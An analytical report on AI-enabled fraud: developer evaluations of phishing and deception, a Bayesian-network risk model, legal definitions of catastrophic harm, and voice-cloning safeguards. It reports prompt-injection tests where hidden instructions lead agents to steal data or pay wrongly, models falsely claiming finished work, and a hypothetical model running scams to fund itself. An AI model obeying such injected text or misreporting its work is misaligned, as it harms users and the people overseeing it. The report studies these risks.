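In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) set out to cover every stage of an attack. They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence staff, and added data on other incidents. From these they chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a website with traffic), intercepting communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through unknown flaws.

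For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or skill from attackers. They used incident records from Mandiant and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. They aim to track the cost of a "basket" of attacks, much as statisticians track the price of a basket of goods to measure inflation, and to see which stages AI makes cheaper. This approach makes sense for phishing, where AI's clearest effect so far is on cost.

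The team then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a now very dated model, on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular). It solved 11: both trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues include phishing in their list of attacks, but none of the techniques they list as covered by their challenges involves deceiving anyone. For the delivery stage, where a phishing email would normally go, they list planting code in a website, intercepting traffic and two ways of gaining more control over a machine. Yet phishing has its own row in their chart of how much AI could cut the cost of each stage, which they based on tests of model capabilities. They had also recommended that realistic tests include simulated user behaviour, and their records of misuse include criminals asking for more persuasive business email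 compromise messages.

The tests covered reconnaissance somewhat better, because the challenges included gathering public information as well as scanning networks. Gemini's success rate on these challenges was 11%. Heiding and colleagues' phishing tool, built on other models, had profiled most of its targets accurately, so the 11% doesn't show that models of that period were bad at researching victims. Mapping a network and reading about an employee are both reconnaissance, but a model's score on one is a poor guide to its ability at the other.

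Rodriguez and colleagues criticise other cyber evaluations for neglecting reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access after getting in). They could also have listed deception, which they name as one of the costly skills that used to limit complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

### What developers report

| Developer | Main cyber tests | Test of deceiving one person | Test of wider manipulation |
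| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Four tests of finding and exploiting flaws | None among the cyber tests | Influence campaign with simulated targets |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Exploits, reverse engineering, network attacks | None among the cyber tests | Not a tracked category |
| Google DeepMind, separate studies (2025 and 2026) | 50 challenges on software and networks | None among the challenges | Trial with 10,101 people on policy, finance and health |
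| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | Hacking challenges | Simulated phishing and scams | No category for it |

OpenAI's system card covers fraud as something the model should refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when someone asks it to commit fraud as an agent. Anthropic also tests how its models handle requests that its usage rules forbid, and those rules prohibit fraud. Such tests measure whether an ordinary user could get help with a scam, but not how good that help would be if a criminal got past the refusals.

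OpenAI also tests whether Astra misleads its users, for example by claiming to have finished work it hasn't. That matters for trusting the model but has little to do with how well it could impersonate a finance chief.

OpenAI has much better evidence on whether outsiders can deceive the model. In one test, the security firm Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, with goals such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. Given 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor. These attacks resemble phishing, but they target the AI instead of an employee. Testing for them makes commercial sense, since customers will not let an agent pay invoices if it can easily be tricked into paying the wrong person.

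The thresholds probably also explain the gap, since a phishing test is easy to leave out if its result can't change a model's rating. Anthropic sorts cyber risk into two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques, while a Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops novel attacks. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. Because phishing is a known technique, even an excellent score for it would not move a model into Tier 2. OpenAI's Critical level similarly depends on unknown flaws or novel attack strategies.

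In Anthropic's influence-campaign test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range for the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and its targets were simulated. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its compliance framework didn't mention manipulation, so the influence campaign has a clearer place in the framework than the announcement suggested.

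That caution about simulated victims is reasonable, but it should also apply when they are used to show that a model is safe. Meta relied partly on simulated victims when it rated Muse Spark's cyber risk as moderate or lower.

### How to test deception

The cheapest method is to have a model write phishing emails and have people or another model grade them. This works for comparing grammar, tone and use of personal details, and it harms no one. But graders know they are reading phishing emails, and they judge whether the emails look persuasive. They may score polished text above a two-line message, apparently from the boss, that could get a busy accountant to send a payment.

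Meta's CyberSecEval 3, a set of security tests that Shengye Wan and colleagues published in 2024, went further by simulating the conversation. One model received details about a target and tried to persuade the target in a chat, a second model played the target, and a judge model graded the attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues describe CyberSecEval 3 as broader than most cyber tests but limited in the attack stages it covers. Meta's Muse Spark test has the same basic design but covers more kinds of fraud.

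Using a model as the victim lets a developer try hundreds of approaches overnight, including ones that would be cruel to try on people. But the result depends heavily on which model plays the victim. A model trained to be agreeable may click on any link, while one told to be sceptical may refuse reasonable requests that a real employee would accept. Updating the victim model can also change every attacker's score. The model is under no pressure from a deadline or a boss, and a simulated chat usually gives it no way to check a request by phoning the real finance chief.

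These flaws would matter less if models ranked in the same order against simulated victims as against real people. A developer could check this by testing the same few models on both. If the rankings matched, it could use the simulation for routine tests and repeat the human trial occasionally. Without that check, a higher score shows only that a model is better at persuading the particular chatbot that plays the victim.

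Trials with human volunteers are the most realistic tests, but they still differ from real attacks in ways that could skew the results. Volunteers have agreed to take part in a study, which may make them more wary or more cooperative than usual. They also can't lose anything that matters, because researchers can't ethically let them wire away their savings.

Consent is harder to handle in these tests than in most research. Explaining the deception beforehand spoils the test, and some participants will feel humiliated if they learn about it afterwards. Employers can send staff fake phishing emails as security training, but staff can't easily refuse. The limits are tightest for the investment scam, because no ethics board should let a researcher fake a three-month romance with a lonely, bereaved person, even though such people are among the most likely victims.

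Human trials are also slow and large. Suppose a new model raises the click rate from 10% to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer would need about 3,800 people for each model, or about 7,700 in total, roughly the size of the German phishing trial. No company will do this before every release, but one might run a trial once a year or share one with its competitors.

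### The Berkeley proposal

Jackson and colleagues at UC Berkeley propose combining imperfect evidence of this kind in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has several possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second variable's probabilities depend on the state of the first.

Their worked case is phishing. The variables they name include:

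- how well the AI writes ("AI linguistic mastery")
- how believable the message is ("lure credibility")
- who the attacker is
- how often defences detect the message, including through email filters
- how quickly defenders adapt

The outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues would take the probabilities from model tests, incident data and expert estimates, giving more weight to more confident experts. New evidence about one variable then changes the probabilities of the others.

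A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. It uses clicks as the outcome because most phishing trials measure them.

| Event | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker's AI writes very well | 50% |
| The email is credible, if the AI writes very well | 80% |
| The email is credible, if it doesn't | 30% |
| A credible email gets past the filter | 50% |
| A crude email gets past the filter | 20% |
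| The employee clicks on a credible email that reaches her | 40% |
| The employee clicks on a crude email that reaches her | 5% |

A credible email has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of getting a click, and a crude one has a 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% chance. The overall chances are therefore:

P(click, AI writes very well) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2%

P(click, AI doesn't) = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%

Before anyone tests the AI, the best estimate is the average of the two, about 11.5%. If a test shows that the AI writes very well, the estimate rises to 16.2%. If the company then improves its filter so that only 20% of credible emails get through, the estimate falls to 6.6%, slightly below the estimate for a weaker AI and the old filter. The network also works in reverse. If an employee has clicked, with the old filter in place and the AI untested, the chance that the attacker's AI writes very well rises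 from 50% to about 71%.

This approach improves on a single score from a writing test, which doesn't account for filters. It also helps developers decide what to measure next, because they can vary each input and see which one changes the answer most.

In this example the answer depends heavily on how often people click on credible emails, and the evidence on that is poor. AI-written, personalised emails got clicks from 10% of recipients in the German trial and 54% in Heiding and colleagues' trial. Replacing the example's 40% with these figures, and assuming the AI writes very well and the old filter is in place, gives an overall risk of 4.2% to 21.8%. The risk could therefore be well below a 15% threshold or already above it, depending on the trial used.

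Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate the threat of phishing because they sell protection against it. They also say that there is not yet a standard way to turn test results into probabilities, and that society, rather than statisticians, should decide how much risk is intolerable. For now, the method seems more useful for choosing tests than for deciding whether to release a model.

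It would also need different variables for other kinds of deception. Email filters do not stop a fake video call. A network for the impersonation payment would need to include whether the employee calls back and whether a second person has to approve the transfer.

### Do thresholds focus too much on novel threats?

Jackson and colleagues also criticise the thresholds that developers test against. They argue that developers concentrate on dramatic new abilities, such as breaking into a fully patched company network without human help, and may overlook how AI improves the ordinary methods attackers already use. The recurring elements in their comparison of industry thresholds include unknown flaws, novel strategies, attacks on infrastructure and full automation, but not deceiving people, although Meta's fraud outcome appears elsewhere in the paper.

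Few of the thresholds include numbers. Magic, a company that builds AI for coding, has a cyber threshold that includes a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation had already cut the cost per phishing victim about thirteenfold, at least where the AI writes as well as a human expert. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. Automating a phishing email cut the work from 30 minutes to one minute. Neither company meant its number to apply to phishing, and the complaint is roughly that such thresholds leave phishing out.

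Developers would probably reply that thresholds are meant for severe harm, and that companies have dealt with phishing for decades. Older and freely available models can already write phishing emails, so a test would add little. By contrast, nobody has a defence ready for an unknown flaw in a browser used by billions of people.

Events since January have helped the developers' case. Jackson and colleagues described an attack on a fully patched network as a low-probability threat that would need several further advances. By September, Astra had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in the official release of a hardened browser. This falls short of taking over a whole company, but it is close enough that the developers were right to be looking for that ability.

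Developers still have reason to test the ordinary methods. A developer with the resources to run an agent against a browser for 41 hours could also run a few thousand simulated phone calls to a help desk, plus an occasional trial with people to check the simulation. The case for skipping these tests is also weaker for voice calls and long conversations than for emails, because there is much less evidence that older models have already reached the ceiling. A simulated company network could also include staff, so that an agent that failed to find a flaw could try asking one of them for a password. This would make it a better test of hacking too.

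## Can many separate fraud losses count as a catastrophe?

Developers can defend leaving phishing out of their tests by arguing that thresholds are for severe harm. Fraud complicates that defence. Americans reported losing more than $20 billion to internet crime in 2025, but the losses were spread across about a million separate cases. Whether they count as severe depends on whether the cases can be added together, and definitions of severe harm differ on this.

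### How the definitions measure harm

In 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as "large-scale devastation", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". In a footnote, Anthropic said it meant "events" of this size, not "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role". A rise in fraud because thousands of scammers write better messages looks much more like a process than an event, so the 2023 definition almost certainly excluded it.

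In its current policy, Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" without numbers. It uses the term in its "plain meaning", for harms such as the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with legal definitions in separate compliance documents. Under this definition, a large total of stolen money is not enough. Fraud might still qualify if it became so common that people stopped trusting phone calls and payment instructions, but the catastrophe would then be the loss of trust.

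OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a similar bar. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says that it set the bar high deliberately and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. The definition doesn't mention events or incidents. The main obstacle to counting gradual losses is that OpenAI also requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable.

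However, OpenAI's research category for models that can survive and copy themselves includes illegal activities that "collectively constitute causing severe harm", whether or not someone told the model to commit them. A model that paid for its own computers by running thousands of scams could fit. OpenAI therefore accepts in principle that separate crimes can add up to severe harm, at least when one self-sustaining system commits them all.

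The legal thresholds are much lower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

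New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definition almost word for word. The earlier version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no "single incident" wording. It counted harm that a developer's release of a model "caused or materially enabled", which would have made it easier to add up many thefts by the same model. It would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, but New York dropped that ban. New York probably made these changes to match California's law, without fraud in mind.

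| Definition | People | Money | One event? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, "events" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No number | No number | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes, "single incident" |
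| New York, original RAISE Act | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Not stated |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes, "single incident" |

### Theft by a model that nobody supervises

SB 53 does name theft by deception. It covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and commits either a cyberattack or an act that, if a human committed it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, "including theft by false pretense". Theft by false pretense means lying to someone so that they willingly hand over their property, as in both the impersonation payment and the investment scam.

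California law puts cyberattacks and fraud in the same clause, with the same $1 billion threshold, so nobody has to decide which one an agent committed. If an agent carried out the Arup fraud on its own, the clause would cover its conduct, subject to that threshold, whether it deceived the employee or used his stolen login details.

The clause also helps interpret OpenAI's legal framework, which lists theft under loss of control without mentioning false pretenses. OpenAI wrote that framework partly to document how it manages catastrophic risks as California defines them, so "theft" there presumably includes money that a victim hands over because of a lie.

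But the clause leaves out most of the fraud that criminals now commit with AI. A model that advises a human is enough for weapons, but for cyberattacks and theft the model has to act without meaningful oversight. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they paste victims' messages into ChatGPT. These workers supervise every reply, so their crimes fall outside the clause however much they steal. An agent that chooses its own victims and runs the chats with nobody reading them fits the clause much better, even if a criminal set it up and collects the money. The California Legislature did not define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether the clause covers cases in between, such as a gang boss who checks the takings once a day.

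The other obstacle is size, because a single incident would need 40 losses as large as Arup's US$25.6 million to pass the $1 billion threshold. Falls in share prices don't count towards the total in either state, so a faked recording of a chief executive that cut a company's market value by $5 billion could still fall short.

If an incident does qualify, the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it under California's law, and within 72 hours under New York's. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Neither law directly forbids releasing a model that could commit a billion-dollar fraud.

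### How much do people lose to fraud?

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, with losses totaling $20.877 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. About 453,000 of the complaints were about cyber-enabled fraud, which accounted for $17.7 billion of the losses.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate count. It received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The FTC calls this the highest figure on record, about 25% above 2024. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, points out that the data overlap, so the two totals can't be added together.

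Both agencies count only what people report. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, an article on the consumer site fraud.org, states that law enforcement believes between 2% and 6.7% of victims report their losses. It also cites an FTC estimate that Americans actually lost $196 billion in a year, compared with $12.5 billion reported for 2024.

Estimates like this are very sensitive to the reporting rate. If the $12.5 billion were 6.7% of all losses, the true figure would be about $187 billion, but if it were 2%, the total would be $625 billion. Both calculations assume that victims who don't report lost as much on average as those who do. That may be wrong, since someone who has lost a house has more reason to call the FBI than someone who has lost $60 on fake concert tickets. But a victim of a romance scam may be too ashamed to tell anyone.

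The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a lower estimate, putting the true cost for 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's total. It also puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the $893 million in complaints that mentioned AI. The Federation seems to have multiplied both figures by the same factor. That accounts for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without realising that the scammer had used AI.

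Many victims cannot tell whether AI was used against them. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports that the bureau contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, and that 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. The shares of losses that victims linked to AI are correspondingly small, at about 7% for investment fraud ($632 million of $8.6 billion), 2% for romance scams and 1% for business email compromise.

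The FBI's count could also be too high in one sense, because criminals who use AI don't necessarily steal more with it. If the daily ChatGPT use that scam insiders described to Gressel and colleagues is typical, AI now plays some part in most of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud. But the same gangs ran the same scams before they had chatbots, and would have stolen some of that money anyway. Nobody can tell from the complaints how much more the gangs stole because they used AI.

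### How much could AI add?

A year's losses equal the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss. If AI multiplies these by a, s and m, then

extra loss = B × (a × s × m − 1)

where B is the baseline loss. With the FBI's 2025 total as B, the formula gives the increase over 2025, a year in which criminals were already using AI.

Suppose attempts rise by half (a = 1.5), the success rate rises by a fifth (s = 1.2) and the average loss stays the same (m = 1). The combined multiplier is 1.8, and the extra loss is $16.7 billion a year, spread across about 807,000 additional cases averaging $20,700 each.

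The values of a and s are invented, because phishing experiments mostly measure clicks rather than payments. Complaint data weakly support leaving m at 1, because complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $39,900, almost the same as the $39,100 average for all cyber-enabled fraud. But the two groups contain different mixes of crime, so the match could be a coincidence.

Whether these losses count as a catastrophe under SB 53 depends on whether separate cases can be added together. The extra $16.7 billion is nearly 17 times the $1 billion threshold, but each case behind it would typically fall far below that threshold. If cases could be added together, a 5% rise in reported losses would be enough to cross it.

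Adding up reported losses isn't enough for OpenAI's threshold. The table shows how much fraud would have to grow to cause an extra $100 billion or $200 billion in losses in a year. The lowest natural reading of "hundreds of billions" is $200 billion.

| Baseline | Extra loss at a multiplier of 1.8 | Multiplier for $100 billion extra | Multiplier for $200 billion extra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI, fraud only: $17.7 billion | $14.2 billion | 6.6 | 12.3 |
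| FBI, all internet crime: $20.9 billion | $16.7 billion | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| Consumer Federation estimate: $148.2 billion | $118.6 billion | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| FTC estimate for 2024: $196 billion | $156.8 billion | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Whether fraud counts as a catastrophe depends more on the estimate of current losses than on any plausible guess about how much AI will add to them. Fraud would have to grow more than tenfold from reported losses to cause severe harm by OpenAI's definition, but it would only have to double from the FTC's estimate of true losses. Both figures cover only the United States, and none of the definitions limits the harm to one country.

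A sixfold rise wouldn't require a sudden jump. If the FBI's total grew by 25% a year, as the FTC's did in 2025, it would reach 5.8 times its present level in about eight years. It is unknown how much of the recent growth is due to AI.

The formula tends to give too high a result for two reasons. First, it treats the multipliers as independent, but many more scam messages would probably make people warier and filters stricter. If attempts tripled and the success rate fell to a third, the extra loss would be zero. Second, it applies the multipliers to all crime. If AI changed only the operations behind a quarter of the baseline losses, the $16.7 billion would fall to $4.2 billion.

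### The case for adding losses up

The simplest argument for counting many separate fraud losses as a catastrophe is that victims are no better off when their losses are separate. If 50,000 households lose $20,000 each, the total is $1 billion, the same as if one large company lost $1 billion. The households probably suffer more, since $20,000 can be a family's entire savings, while a big company may recover in a few years. A definition that includes the company's loss but excludes the households' losses is based on how concentrated the loss is.

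Releasing a model is also a single decision by its developer, and it can be judged by its effect on every crime the model makes easier. A carmaker couldn't excuse a faulty brake by pointing out that each crash happened on a different road. The comparison is imperfect because fraud, unlike brake failure, requires a criminal. But many thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks concern the misuse of models, so developers already accept some responsibility for what criminals do with them.

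In its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured a model's catastrophic risk against a world without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which each company excuses its own model by pointing to the others. The same logic applies to fraud, where developers may argue that a scammer who couldn't use their model would use another company's. If ten similar models each account for a tenth of the extra losses, every developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, even though the ten models together account for all of those losses.

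Fraud also does more than financial harm. Some victims kill themselves, and others lose their homes or the means to pay for care. The FBI received 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. At a hypothetical rate of one suicide per thousand cases, that would mean about 62 deaths, more than SB 53's figure of 50. Separate cases, if counted together, could therefore pass the death threshold as well as the financial one.

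### The case against

SB 53 counts "loss of" property as well as damage to it, so it covers stolen money even though economists would object that theft is largely a transfer. When a thief takes $20,000, the thief gains what the victim loses, whereas a destroyed power station is gone for everyone. The objection is fair as a point about total wealth, but it matters little here because the money often goes to gangs that hold trafficked workers captive, and banks and customers spend a great deal on precautions. OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" is less clear than SB 53's wording, so a developer could more easily argue that it excludes transfers.

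Recovery and adaptation are better objections. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, can alert banks quickly enough for them to freeze some victims' money. Agents who contacted 3,780 victims of investment scams prevented an estimated $225.8 million in losses, according to SecureWorld, or about $60,000 per victim. That is a success, but the amount equals only about 3% of reported losses from investment scams.

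Gradual harm leaves time to respond, unlike a biological attack. Developers test for dangerous capabilities before release because waiting for the first disaster would allow too much harm. With fraud, a company can release a model, watch what criminals do with it and tighten its controls, while banks change their payment rules. This is a strong reason to treat fraud differently, but it depends on someone noticing that the harm is growing.

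If most victims of a scam don't know it is happening, and complaint forms can't show what AI added, AI-driven fraud could rise steeply for a long time before anyone identified the cause. Weak attribution makes it hard to blame a model for the losses, and it also undermines any promise to adapt once they appear.

Losses also have to be added up over a set period, and none of the definitions gives one. An extra $16.7 billion a year comes to $200 billion in twelve years. Without a time limit, almost any persistent harm eventually counts as a catastrophe, and the term no longer helps developers decide what to test first. Road accidents kill far more people each year than most disasters. Governments regulate cars heavily without calling the yearly total a catastrophe, and a society can take fraud just as seriously without using that label.

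On balance, frauds by unconnected criminals who use the same model shouldn't count as one catastrophe. The total yearly losses are still a good reason for developers to measure how much their models help criminals commit fraud.

### Is one automated campaign one incident?

The harder case is an agent that runs a huge number of scams for a single operator. The average loss in the FBI's complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud is roughly $117,000, so the agent would need about 8,500 victims to take $1 billion. Americans reported losing about seven times that amount to this type of fraud in 2025, so the operation would be enormous but conceivable.

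Neither California's law nor New York's defines "single incident." One could count by effect, so that each victim's loss is an incident, or by cause, so that all the losses from one operation are a single incident. People usually count computer attacks by cause. For example, the NotPetya malware of 2017 damaged companies in many countries but is normally described as one attack.

A scam campaign is harder to treat as a single incident. NotPetya did most of its damage within days of one release, while an investment scam takes months, and each victim makes a separate decision to pay. The word "single" must also exclude some cases, and a series of thefts from unrelated people is an obvious candidate. In its findings, the California Legislature gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk, but doesn't mention scams.

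Counting losses by cause rather than by victim still seems the better reading for an automated campaign. The Legislature included theft by false pretense, and very few people or companies could be tricked out of more than $1 billion at once. If each victim were a separate incident, those words would rarely apply. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to serve its purposes.

A workable rule would treat losses as one incident when the same operator controls the agents and could stop them all with one instruction. Eight thousand scams run from one account would then be a single incident, even if they lasted a year, while scams by eight thousand different criminals would be separate incidents, even if they all used the same model and wording.

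The developer may be the only one able to apply this rule. Victims in different states see only their own cases. IC3 combines related complaints before referring them to investigators, but it can work only with what victims report. A developer can see whether thousands of conversations come from one account, or from many accounts that share a payment card. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that closes accounts one by one without checking whether they are connected might never discover an incident to report.

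## Why do voice-cloning and deepfake tools fall outside frontier AI frameworks?

Voice-cloning tools fall outside frontier frameworks because each framework covers only the models of the company that wrote it, and none of the twelve companies on METR's list specialises in voices. Laws on frontier AI also exclude these tools because training them takes little computing power and they do only one job. A developer can spot a scam campaign only if the scammers use its models, but the faked voice in an impersonation scam often comes from another company's software or from a free model on the scammer's own laptop.

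### How voice cloning works

A voice-cloning system converts a short recording of someone speaking into a *speaker representation*, a list of numbers that captures what makes the voice recognisable, such as its pitch and texture. A speech generator then combines that list with any text to produce audio that sounds like the person saying it. The generator has already learned from many thousands of voices how speech differs between people, so it can copy a new voice without further training.

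*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-cloning model that anyone can download from the US company Zyphra. The model was trained on 6.1 million hours of audio and can represent a speaker with 192 numbers. A version for web browsers generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air, and the speech starts in under a second on both.

Clark and colleagues used software to score how closely voices match, on a scale from 0 to 100. The clones scored 81.2 against the recordings they copied, while a second genuine recording of the same speaker scored 73.8. The higher score doesn't show that the clones sound more like the speaker, because a clone may copy quirks of one particular recording and Zyphra trained the model partly to raise this score. People in listening tests accept clones less readily.

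The recording can be short. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the likeness stopped improving after about four seconds of sample audio. The Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026) kept improving up to 20 or 30 seconds, but loud background noise made it skip 29% to 49% of the words. Most executives who have given a public talk have provided more than enough audio.

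Voice cloning is also cheap. The cheapest plan that includes it from Speechify, a text-to-speech company, costs $19 a month, billed annually, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). For *BanglaBox* (2026), researchers adapted a free model to a new language, Bangla, in 28 hours on a single high-end chip. Renting the chip for that long would cost $84 at a hypothetical price of $3 an hour.

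### Too small and too narrow

Frontier AI laws mostly measure models by *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations it took to train them. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in use at each step, and D is the number of units of data the model processes in training. ZONOS3-Mini uses 100 million parameters at each step and processed 4.5 trillion units of data, so its main training run took about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations.

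| | Training compute (operations) | Compared with ZONOS3-Mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZONOS3-Mini, main training run | 2.7 × 10²¹ (estimate) | 1 |
| EU: sign of a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 37 times |
| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3,700 times |
| California and New York: frontier model | 10²⁶ | 37,000 times |

The estimate leaves out later fine-tuning and the separate models that encode voices and compress audio. But even if N included all 886 million of the model's parameters, the result would be 2.4 × 10²², about a quarter of the lowest threshold.

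Larger speech models come closer to the EU's lower threshold. Fish Audio Drama 3, a competitor to ZONOS3-Mini, uses 3 billion parameters at each step. Training a model of that size on as much data as ZONOS3-Mini used would take about 8.1 × 10²² operations, just under the threshold.

A speech model that crossed that threshold still wouldn't fall under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a text-to-speech model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is well over the threshold but isn't general-purpose if it can do only that one job. Only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk, so the duty to assess harmful manipulation doesn't apply to a voice cloner, whatever its size. California's law similarly covers only models designed for a wide range of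 tasks.

Video generators are harder to classify. The Commission treats text-to-video models as potentially general-purpose because their output is varied. A face-swapping tool that alters existing footage is more like the Commission's example of a model that fills in damaged parts of images, which is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

Company policies have similar limits. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework only to models that meet California's definition of a frontier model or the EU's definition of systemic risk. It says its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so that framework could in principle cover a speech model. But none of the categories the framework tracks is about impersonating people, so even perfect voice cloning wouldn't reach any of the framework's thresholds.

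### Consent checks, blocked voices and watermarks

Providers of cloning tools set their own safeguards, and these vary a lot. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025), the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports examined products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked users only to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration. Descript required a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports found this easy to get around.

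The Consumer Federation's complaint suggests that little had changed at Speechify by July 2026. Law students at UCLA prepared the complaint to get regulators to act against the company. They report that Speechify shows users a script for the speaker to read aloud but doesn't check that the recording matches it. They also cloned Joe Biden's voice and had it repeat the message of a fake Biden phone call that told New Hampshire voters to skip the 2024 primary. Speechify also accepted a test script in which a boss stuck in a meeting asks an employee to buy gift cards. The complaint is one side of a dispute, but the students tested the product themselves.

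Some voice-cloning companies do more than others to prevent misuse. ElevenLabs blocks users from cloning certain politicians' voices and can trace audio made with its tools back to an account. Resemble AI adds an inaudible watermark to its audio.

These measures suit some of the four cases better than others. A list of blocked voices can protect a president from an influence campaign, but no company will list the finance chief of every engineering firm. A watermark is more useful to a journalist with time to examine a recording than to an employee on a call. Tracing comes too late to save the victim's money, and it may not identify the offender. Speechify, for example, requires only an email address to open an account, according to the Federation.

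### Voice Engine and the free alternatives

OpenAI was more cautious with its cloning tool, Voice Engine, which needs a 15-second sample. It announced the tool in March 2024 but gave access only to a small group of partners, who had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners the voice was artificial. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used it. It suggested that any wide release should include checks that the original speaker had consented and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could clone. A year later it still hadn't released the tool widely. It has since offered custom voices to approved business customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker giving consent.

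This probably kept criminals from using Voice Engine, but not from cloning voices. All six products that Consumer Reports examined were already available a year after Voice Engine's preview began.

Free models have largely caught up with paid ones at reproducing a speaker's voice. In Clark and colleagues' comparison on clean recordings in four languages, ZONOS3-Mini scored 83.1 for similarity and ElevenLabs' latest model scored 82.9. ElevenLabs still got fewer words wrong, especially with ordinary, noisier recordings. Clark and colleagues describe no consent check or watermark for ZONOS3-Mini. Either would have limited value, because Zyphra also released the code, and users can remove safeguards from software they run themselves.

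### Which other rules apply?

The EU's main rule on synthetic media, Article 50 of the AI Act, has applied since August 2, 2026, and has no compute threshold. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market then had until December 2 to comply, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026).

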